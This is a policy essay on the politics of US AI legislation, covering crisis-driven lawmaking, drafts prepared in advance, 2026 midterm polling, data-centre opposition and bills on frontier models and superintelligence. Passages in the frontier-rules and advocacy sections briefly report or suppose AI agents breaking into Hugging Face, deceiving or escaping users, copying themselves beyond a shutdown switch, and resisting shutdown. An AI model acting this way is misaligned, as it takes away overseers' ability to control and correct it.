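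In 1990 Congress passed a programme to control acid rain, which forms when pollution from sources such as coal-fired power plants mixes with moisture in the air. The programme limited total sulphur dioxide emissions and gave power plants permits they could trade. A plant that could cut its pollution cheaply could sell spare permits to one that couldn't, so the country could reach the limit at a lower total cost.

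Opposing economic and political interests had blocked a new clean air law for nearly a decade. *Four Pathways of Power* (Conlan, Beam and Posner, 2002) describes how environmental economists spent years researching tradable permits and persuading policy experts and officials to support them. Both parties and the White House eventually did, though the idea had little popular appeal.

Politics also changed. George H. W. Bush had promised during his 1988 campaign to be an environmental president. In early 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted acid rain controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Kingdon would call this a political window. The long preparation may not have been enough without it, but the proposal did not need a disaster to pass.

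In this case, unlike the crisis cases, an outside advocacy group had a large role in the drafting. Staff from the Environmental Defense Fund worked with the White House on the trading plan. They had years to build that relationship, and the president wanted a proposal.

Conlan and colleagues cite permit trading as an example of an "analytic" route to a law, in which experts agree on a solution and persuade the people in power. They also describe a "symbolic" route, in which a simple moral appeal makes a bill hard to oppose. For example, in 1986 both chambers unanimously passed a law to remove asbestos from schools, even though the science was incomplete and the costs ran into billions of dollars. Few legislators wanted to be seen leaving children in danger. Of the other two routes, one depends on bargaining between interest groups and the other on a party with large majorities.

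A different kind of preparation probably helps on each route. Auditing frontier models looks more like permit trading, because it depends on technical details that few voters will follow. A bill to protect children from AI companions might be able to take the symbolic route, where an appealing story could matter more than years of research.

Fehsenfeld (2021), in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy*, looked for the conditions that let Congress address long-term problems, but not all four of his cases show Congress acting without a crisis.

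| Case | What drove it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Serious pollution incidents, bestselling books and strong public pressure | Passed almost unanimously and has lasted |
| Dodd-Frank financial reform, 2010 | The financial crisis and an active president | Passed with three Republican votes in the Senate; the Trump administration later weakened it |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases, 2009–10 | Broad but weak public support | Passed the House, but never got a Senate vote |
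| Energy research funding, 2010–18 | Lobbying by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank | Congress raised annual energy research budgets by 1.5% |

Fehsenfeld found that Congress was more likely to act when the president was involved, groups had mobilised enough of the public to frighten both parties, and somebody had a proposal ready. He thinks having a proposal "just in time" matters more than having an elegant one, because Congress can fix mistakes later. The Clean Air Act had known flaws, and Congress amended it several times.

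The cap-and-trade bill failed even though it was technically sound and used essentially the same mechanism as the acid rain program, which had almost two decades of experience behind it by 2009. But limits on greenhouse gases would have affected far more of the economy, and the bill's sponsors made so many concessions to industry that a major environmental coalition withdrew its support.

Only the research funding clearly passed without a crisis or widespread public pressure, and it was a small change. Fehsenfeld describes his study as exploratory, and he chose its four cases partly because they were well documented, so they can't establish a general rule. The pattern would still fit a milder version of Friedman's first claim, in which small changes can pass in normal times but large ones usually need something to disrupt ordinary politics. Acid rain trading is a fairly clear exception.

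### Treaties ready for an AI crisis

The British think tank Chatham House has applied Friedman's idea to international agreements on AI. Its paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding agreements are close to impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China each put national advantage first. The paper argues that a crisis could change this quickly, so governments should draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now.

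In these drafts, governments would need to settle the main duties, definitions and methods of enforcement in advance. They would also need to write the agreement in separable parts, so that negotiators could use the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would need to enforce it wherever possible, because setting up a new one takes time.

In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. A US-led draft had existed for years, so countries could finish the agreement relatively quickly once they wanted one. This is good evidence that old drafts save time. The agreement did not follow a sudden disaster, so it supports preparing for a change in political will, whatever causes it.

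Wilkinson and colleagues also studied three crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened bank regulation and created the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed because no international body had the authority to act or a prepared way to do so.

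COVID-19's official death toll is more than 7 million, and the true total may be 19 to 36 million. Yet the pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Countries disagreed about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. The World Health Organization already existed, but it couldn't force governments to do anything.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is more useful when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Many plausible AI crises would not meet all of these conditions. If one American company's agents attacked Chinese banks, for example, the cause might be clear, but the two governments would have more reason to blame each other than to cooperate.

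The paper acknowledges that governments may not use the drafts even in a crisis, since that depends on political will at the time. It also recommends that governments go beyond drafting and pass emergency powers now, such as a power to demand data from AI companies, that would take effect only under predefined conditions. Legislators might find a rule easier to accept if it did nothing until an emergency. But they would have to pass it before the crisis, so this approach gives up the main advantage of waiting.

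### Passage or content?

Each proposal below existed before Congress made its decision. The fourth column gives the time from the event to the president's signature.

| Proposal | Earlier version | Sudden event | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider surveillance powers | 1990s | September 11 | After 45 days |
| Bank rescue | April 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | After 18 days |
| Cyber incident reporting | July 2020 | SolarWinds hack | After about 15 months |
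| Wider background checks on gun buyers | 1999 | Sandy Hook shooting | None in 2013 |
| Acid rain trading | 1980s | None | Enacted in 1990 |
| National Cyber Director | July 2020 | None | Enacted in January 2021 |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases | Before 2009 | None | None |

These cases are far too few, and too famous, to estimate how often prepared proposals pass with or without a crisis. They do show that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proposal to pass. In the two fastest cases, in 2001 and 2008, Congress was going to pass something anyway, so having a text ready seems to have had little effect on whether it acted. Preparation mainly helped officials decide what it would pass.

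Influence over a law's content can still be very valuable. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of an alarming AI incident in the next three years, and a 40% chance that Congress responds to it with a law. If an advocacy group has a 5% chance of getting an audit requirement into that law without a draft and a 20% chance with one, then preparing a draft raises the overall chance of an audit requirement from 1% to 4%. The chance that Congress passes an AI law in response to an incident is 20% either way.

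A law's content also matters to people who would prefer no law to a bad one. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the banking rules written after 2008, though the crisis affected them too. If an AI crisis makes a law nearly certain, a group that has prepared nothing will probably have to accept somebody else's proposal.

Preparation seems more likely to affect passage when it reduces opposition to a bill. Tradable permits made pollution cuts cheaper, which helped politicians end a stalemate that had lasted most of the 1980s. An audit proposal might benefit in the same way if it included a cheap method that auditors could use. Finished text alone wouldn't reduce opposition, as the vote on background checks shows.

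This is a problem for the strictest version of the prepare-and-wait strategy, in which advocates keep a proposal to themselves until a crisis comes. The economists behind permit trading published their plan, argued for it and dealt with objections for years, and the commission's staff gave their drafts to committees before SolarWinds. AI advocates can follow these examples without running a public campaign for a law that Congress won't pass yet, but they need to show their proposals to people who might object.

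## How does public concern about AI affect particular bills?

Legislators care how many people agree with a bill, but they also care how many will choose a candidate because of it. Roughly nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun buyers in 2013, for example, and the Senate amendment to expand them still failed. Large majorities of Americans have wanted AI regulated since at least 2023, but few voted based on the issue until 2026. Even then, much of the anger was about data centres, and that anger helps some AI bills much more than others.

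### Support came before salience

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more worried than excited about the spread of AI into everyday life in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 respondents, up from 37% when Pew first asked in 2021. The figure had already reached 52% in August 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and stayed within two points of that in 2024 and 2025, although concern kept rising among adults under 30.

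People can be concerned about AI without wanting a law, but Pew also found strong support for regulation early. In 2023, 67% of people who had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating them than that it would go too far. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults a similar question about AI in general, and 58% said "not far enough" while 21% said "too far". The two results don't show that support fell, because the earlier question covered only people who had heard of chatbots. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 80% said it should.

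These questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers suggest that support was high well before the 2026 campaign, so a rise in support probably isn't why AI became an election issue.

Fear of losing jobs has grown recently. Pew found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers surveyed by Gallup in 2026 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

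### How much did AI matter to voters?

Salience is harder to measure than support, because the answer depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In the November 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring and many others have quoted the combined figure of 56%. In early October, Pew asked about AI separately from data centres, and 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

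Far fewer voters name AI when they have to choose one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that, after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of the list of things that drove people's votes.

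| Poll, autumn 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% very important |
| NBC | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| Buchanan's firm, Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

(The questions are paraphrased from press accounts, except that Pew's answer category is its own.)

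All four results can be true, since a voter can call ten issues important but name only one as the most important. The 56% is also well below other results from the same exit poll, in which about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). The exit poll also asked voters to pick a top issue, but AI was apparently not an option, since the six choices listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100%.

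Salience still seems to have risen a lot. Reason argues that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a large change. This is a reasonable guess, but answers to the same question from both years would be better evidence.

The exit poll is at least large. The research firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters, and the full sample has a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). Pew's survey had 3,917 registered voters (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). But similar exit-poll figures from different broadcasters are probably not independent confirmation, since all the national networks and AP used a single survey for the previous year's elections (SSRS, 2025).

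### What does the 56% combine?

Reports differ on what the exit poll asked. Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues describe a question about "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes one about "AI data centers", which would make it a question about the facilities rather than AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same 23% and 33% as if the question had been about data centres alone.

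If the question did combine AI and data centres, a farmer worried about water and a programmer worried about losing control of AI could both have answered "crucial". Suppose that 40% of voters cared only about data centres, 6% only about AI and 10% about both. Then 56% would have answered "crucial", but AI itself would have mattered to only 16%. If instead 6% cared only about data centres and 40% only about AI, the total would be the same, but AI would have mattered to 50%. The difference would matter to a senator deciding whether to support audits of AI developers, but the exit poll doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

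Other surveys help explain the opposition to data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Most people did not mention AI itself, but they may still have been thinking of it, since people tend to answer open questions with the first reason that comes to mind.

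CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good mostly oppose local data centres, while those who think AI will help society are more open to them. In Brent Buchanan's poll, voters choosing which industries Democrats should crack down on put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters therefore connect AI with data centres, but not everyone who voted against a data centre necessarily supports frontier AI rules.

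### Why would a legislator care?

Salience can change how a legislator votes on a bill by changing how that vote affects the next election. In an invented example, 70% of a senator's voters favour an AI bill and 10% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change who they vote for over the issue, supporting the bill gains the senator 0.7 points and loses 1 point. If the bill becomes more salient and 3% of the supporters would do so, the senator gains 2.1 points and still loses 1. The senator then has an electoral reason to support the bill, even though no voter has changed their mind about it.

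Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, seems to have made a calculation like this. In 2025 he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost the election, to a Democrat who said it was a pause "in name only".

It isn't clear that opposing data centres won many votes. Reason notes that Democrats who featured the issue in their adverts tended to do worse than those who did not. It argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so voters had less reason to choose between them on that issue. Democrats may also have used these adverts mostly in difficult races. But politicians respond to the risk they think they face, and a governor's reversal is good evidence that he thought the risk was real.

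Media scrutiny makes it riskier for legislators to make quiet concessions to industry. A senator can weaken an obscure bill in committee without many voters noticing, but if newspapers have covered a bill for months, they are likely to report the change. Party leaders also have more reason to spend floor time on an issue that has the public's attention.

However, leaders and committee chairs have to believe that voters care. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Attention can also create new obstacles. Lau and colleagues report that after the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take the subject away from their own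 committees.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies, including abortion, gun control and health care. State law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, though more often on salient policies. Salience may not be the cause, because salient policies might also differ in other ways, such as being easier to understand. Still, the result fits the history of AI bills before 2026, when large majorities said they wanted regulation and Congress passed very little.

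### When business wins quietly

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on issues few voters care about. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power. Politicians had little to gain from learning a technical subject that voters ignored, so they deferred to managers, who knew it well. Business groups also had a large role in the informal committees that wrote the rules, and journalists relied on them for explanations.

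Culpepper contrasts this with executive pay, which made voters angry. Their anger gave politicians a reason to act against managers, whose expertise and lobbying then helped them less. He thinks business has less of an advantage in fights that get a lot of public attention, but still sometimes wins.

Frontier AI regulation before 2026 looks much like his quiet cases. It was technical, few voters followed it, and AI companies employed many of the people who understood the systems. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) cites William Gormley's older term for this, "board room politics", in which experts and industry settle complex questions that the public ignores.

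The managers in Culpepper's study of takeovers mostly wanted the same thing, whereas AI companies disagree about some rules. AI companies can also afford to fight publicly, as Uber, Lyft and other app companies did in 2020, when they spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Leading the Future, a political network focused on AI, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025 and has supported candidates from both parties.

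Culpepper's argument also suggests that a bill could attract a lot of public attention at one stage and little at another. Voters may force Congress to hold a vote on AI safety, but very few of them will follow how the bill defines an "independent" auditor. Companies could fail to stop a law and still win most of the arguments over its definitions. Advocates who understand the details are probably most useful when those definitions are being decided.

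### Does Congress follow public attention?

Schiff tested whether public attention to AI leads Congress to pay attention to it. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to identify messages about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, and compared how the weekly numbers changed.

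Members of Congress posted about 6.7 messages on AI in an average week. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large weekly increase, members posted about 1.5 more.

| Subject of the messages | Rise in messages from Congress | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI overall | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13.1% | No |
| International competition | 3.7% | No |

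A rise in messages from Congress predicted only a 2.4% rise in messages from the public, so the influence seems to have run mainly from the public to Congress. A second model, of effects over the following weeks, produced a similar pattern. Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on their attention to ethical questions.

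The evidence that ethics is different is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimates for ethics and innovation are both uncertain, and the gap between 13% and 20% is small enough that it could be due to chance. The study provides stronger evidence that the public influenced Congress on innovation than that it did not on ethics. Schiff also warns that something else, such as a news event, could have prompted both the public and Congress to post.

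People who post with #AI are not typical voters either. About 19% of their messages were about innovation and 5% about ethics. Yet the share of Congress's messages on AI that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years. Members evidently took up the subject without much public pressure, perhaps because of researchers, advocates or journalists. This is mildly encouraging for early advocates, since it suggests that legislators can become interested in AI's risks before voters do. But Schiff measured what members posted, and members risk far less by posting about an issue than by voting on it.

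An experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), tested what gets legislators' attention when an advocate contacts them directly. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators and offered them material on AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI's effects, expert information, or, as a control, a more basic message about the think tank.

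Stories and expert information each raised engagement, such as clicking on a link, by roughly 30% compared with the basic message. If 10 in 100 legislators would have clicked after the basic message, about 13 would click after a story. Stories worked about as well as expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject.

Because the emails were randomly assigned, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter study. It shows that advocates can get some attention for AI policy without first making it a big public issue. However, there is no evidence from the experiment that legislators who clicked were more likely to sponsor a bill. The emails were also sent before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer groups were competing for legislators' time on AI.

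### Limits on data centres

Public concern about AI in 2026 most directly helps data-centre bills. Data centres are visible, and people can object to one near their home without knowing how AI works. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In November, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers, Mills reports.

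Of the public's concerns about AI, electricity bills seem to have the most influence in Congress. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the energy bill mentioned earlier, which a group including the Republican Shelley Moore Capito had introduced in September. It would change federal permitting and tell energy regulators to protect households from costs that data centres create. The permitting changes may have attracted many of the votes, so the count doesn't reliably measure support for limiting data centres.

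Abbott's pause shows how a quick response can be partly symbolic. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after he announced it, and the state then shut down the automated system responsible. Even a strict local ban may have little effect on AI as a whole. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought that projects might move to other states. That would still satisfy voters who mainly wanted to protect their water supply, but not people worried about dangerous models.

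### Protecting children

Child-protection bills gain from a different kind of concern. The victims are easy to identify and sympathise with, and few legislators want to explain a vote against protecting them. The 1986 law on asbestos in schools passed by the same "symbolic" route.

The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it less than a year after senators first introduced it.

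Civil liberties groups objected that the law had too few safeguards against false removal requests, and that platforms would therefore remove lawful material to be safe. Their objections had little effect on the vote. A sympathetic cause can get a bill passed quickly, but it makes legislators reluctant to be seen delaying the bill over a drafting problem.

Strong support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, though. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill about social media, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Businesses can also limit how strict a child-protection law is. In October 2025, California's governor signed a bill requiring safety measures for companion chatbots, such as procedures for users who mention suicide. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill, saying that it might keep minors from using chatbots at all. Technology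 companies had opposed the stricter bill.

Bills about children can pass, so advocates of frontier AI rules may want to begin with them. Nick Penniman, the founder of Issue One, said at the event Mills covered that he understood this approach but that "we need to go big" because time would move quickly. He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. A chatbot law could give legislators experience with AI, but its main requirements would do little to prevent a frontier model from helping someone attack a power grid.

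### Frontier model rules

Rules for frontier models benefit most from public concern about AI systems causing serious accidents or escaping control. A hack by a company's own AI agents might lead people to demand safety audits, but concern about electricity costs would not. Most people already support regulation in principle, so public attention probably helps these bills mainly by getting them a hearing and a vote.

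Public concern offers little guidance on what a bill should contain. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A poll can show that voters like the general idea, but Congress would still have to decide what evidence the secretary should need and how quickly a company could appeal.

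A rushed bill is most likely to go wrong in its details. For example, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. This requirement is easy to explain to voters and worth having, but a company might meet it by showing that it can turn off its own servers, which would not stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. A more useful rule would probably also require testing the shutdown in realistic conditions.

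### A ban on superintelligence

In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the poll. This is high support for a drastic policy, but "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, and the poll did not measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

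Fear of losing control of AI is the public concern that would most help a ban on superintelligence. Opposition to data centres helps less, and could even lead voters to settle for something else. For example, a person who wants lower electricity bills may be satisfied when technology companies pay for their own power, although this would not stop them from building superintelligence.

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

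The definition would need careful work before the bill could operate as a law. If meeting one criterion were enough, the definition might already cover existing systems, since AI already speeds up AI research and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a system had to meet every criterion, a company could avoid the ban by training it to fail one. Sponsors who expect a bill to fail have little reason to settle such questions, because the bill can still show voters where they stand. Such a bill may help build support, but much of the drafting would remain undone if Congress suddenly became willing to pass a ban.

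| Proposal | Concern that helps it most | Likely weakness of a rushed version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | Electricity, water and noise | Leaves loopholes or moves construction elsewhere |
| Child protection | Harm to identifiable children | Restricts lawful speech, or leaves other AI risks alone |
| Frontier model rules | Accidents and loss of control | Requires audits or shutdown plans that prove little |
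| Ban on superintelligence | Loss of control and extinction | Covers existing systems, or is easy to evade |

Fear of unemployment does not clearly help any of these four, although it is widespread and growing. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who were afraid of what AI would do to their careers. When the moderator of the event Mills covered asked how policymakers should respond, Mamo said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but added that it would be hard to tell when AI had caused a layoff. A Senate bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds would set up a commission to look for policy answers.

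## Can early advocacy make a law less likely to pass?

Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, thinks even competent advocacy can do harm if it comes too soon, whereas Green-Lowe's case for campaigning now relies heavily on the premise that it rarely does. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) looked back at the two years after ChatGPT's release, when groups worried about frontier AI tried to turn sudden political attention into binding rules. By December 2024, California's SB 1047 had failed, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU had passed its AI Act, but the effort had used up a lot of goodwill. Leicht doubted that this work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Advocates had raised awareness, but he expected medium-sized AI accidents to do that anyway.

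He thinks pushing for laws early backfires because warnings that don't come true damage advocates' credibility, rules against future harms impose burdens before they bring benefits, opponents get organised, and allies tie the issue to one party. But he said that anyone who believed 2023 was the only chance to pass strong rules should have pushed harder, and that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

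Leicht has since changed his advice several times. In February 2025, he warned in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* against "poisoned wins", such as state AI bills whose flaws opponents would later blame on the safety movement. He also doubted that waiting for a disaster was a sound strategy, because the first one might be catastrophic. That September, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he opposed creating a popular movement to pressure policymakers. By January 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he recommended preparing for the period right after the midterms and passing something before the next primaries.

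By April 2026, Leicht's main worry had changed. In *Seductive Salience*, he argued that public attention makes AI policy volatile, so advocates should avoid drawing attention to rules that need precision. He conceded that interesting Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in AI safety "sounds a lot like success", but he thought their proposal was badly designed and had almost no chance of passing. He was mostly arguing that campaigning produces worse laws, which could be true even if campaigning makes Congress more likely to pass one.

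### Warnings that have not come true

To justify strict rules on a technology that doesn't exist yet, advocates have to describe vividly what could go wrong. Leicht says that they usually hedge, but officials remember the frightening scenario and forget the hedges. In his example, some decision-makers came away thinking that AI-assisted pathogens were a much more urgent danger than they were. When later evidence suggested that the biological risk from existing models was limited, advocates who had emphasised it lost credibility. Leicht doesn't name these decision-makers or estimate how many there were, so it is hard to know how much credibility the advocates lost.

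In 2024 Leicht listed three technologies that advocates wanted to regulate before they existed: models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks, models that made bioterrorism easier, and agents that could deceive or escape their users. Less than two years later, in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarming hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two of the three warnings now look much more credible than they did when he wrote.

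In ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, an interview from summer 2026, Leicht said cyber risk was frightening senior officials, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were closely involved. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing had intervened dramatically. Such a response would be surprising if failed warnings had made officials generally unwilling to listen.

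But the officials may not have been listening to safety advocates. According to Leicht, Bessent became involved because banks worried about hacking contacted the Treasury. Officials who can see what a model does, and hear about it from banks, don't need to trust an advocacy group. An advocacy group's credibility probably matters more for dangers that nobody has demonstrated.

Leicht thinks the government's approach focuses far too much on cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software before attackers can use the model, but early access to a model that designs pathogens would not let anyone stockpile vaccines against all of them. So policy seems weakest on biological risk, which he says advocates exaggerated. This fits his theory, but officials may have concentrated on the danger they had just seen. Comparing congressional offices that heard the early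 biological warnings with offices that didn't could help separate the two explanations.

Advocates can reduce this problem by specifying what a model must be able to do before a risk becomes serious. Officials could then check for that ability instead of treating a year without incidents as evidence that the advocates were wrong.

### Costs now, benefits later

Leicht's point about costs applies even when a warning is correct. Companies immediately notice the paperwork that a rule against a future danger creates, but the rule is unlikely to tangibly improve anyone's life in the near term. This makes it easy to build a broad coalition against the rule.

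Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that would cost $100 billion, and a rule costing $1 billion a year would prevent it. The rule prevents an average of $2 billion in losses a year, twice what it costs. But there is a 90% chance that no accident would have happened in the first five years even without the rule. In that case, critics can point to $5 billion in costs and no benefit. Even if the rule does prevent an accident, voters may never find out.

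Green-Lowe replies that the costs are small, and puts those of the rules CAIP wanted at less than 1% of the AI industry's 2025 revenue. He also thinks waiting for the technology to stabilize is pointless, because new AI advances now arrive before people have adjusted to the previous ones. These are good reasons to think the rules are worth having, but they don't make the benefits more visible.

Legislators can keep a law's early burdens low. California, New York and Illinois passed fairly light frontier AI laws without first having a major AI disaster in their states. Modest rules can therefore pass even when their benefits are invisible, though that invisibility may be one reason the rules are modest.

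### Do early bills create opponents or reveal them?

Some critics of SB 1047, including smaller technology companies and academics who favour open-source AI, kept opposing it after its sponsor made substantial concessions. Leicht expects them to be more effective against the next bill, because they now know each other and know which attacks to use. Green-Lowe thinks a serious bill would meet the same opposition whenever it appeared.

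Both could be partly right. A company's interest in avoiding regulation exists before any bill does, but a coalition with shared arguments and a political fund may not. The number of lobbyists a company employs shows that it could fight a safety bill, but not how hard it would have fought without an earlier battle. The two views do make different predictions:

| Comparison | If early bills create opposition | If early bills reveal it |
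|---|---|---|
| Similar bills in two states, one of which had an earlier fight | Stronger opposition in the state with the earlier fight | About equal opposition |
| Before and after a sponsor removes a disputed provision | Critics of that provision keep fighting | Critics of that provision mostly drop out |
| An unrelated AI bill after a safety fight | The same coalition opposes it too | Only companies it affects oppose it |

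Comparing states in the same year is important because the AI industry has grown so quickly that almost any bill would face richer opponents in 2026 than in 2023. Even then, the states would differ in other ways, because advocates don't choose states at random. California, for example, has both early bills and many AI companies.

Opposition can be weaker early on, contrary to Green-Lowe's premise that it is constant. In 2022, Colorado legislators considered limiting the use of facial recognition by police and schools. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found that only two witnesses testified against the bill, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The bill passed. The paper reports that AI developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated, which gives advocates a reason to act before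 companies organise.

The biggest new opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It launched after the fight over SB 1047. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as one of several corporate groups that copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. AI investors therefore had a successful model to follow and would probably have copied it eventually even if nobody had introduced an early safety bill.

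Early bills did influence whom the network attacked. One of its first advertisements targeted Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta also launched a super PAC, partly to counter state regulation of AI. This suggests that state bills influenced where the industry directed its spending more than they caused that spending.

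### What the money achieved in 2026

The two largest political networks focused on AI disagreed about regulation, but both had backers in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

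| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal rules in place of state rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Counts of the spending vary slightly. Sledge, using federal records, put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

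Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them ran in safe seats, so its success rate is little evidence of influence. According to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future evidently didn't hold back for lack of money, since it still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis.

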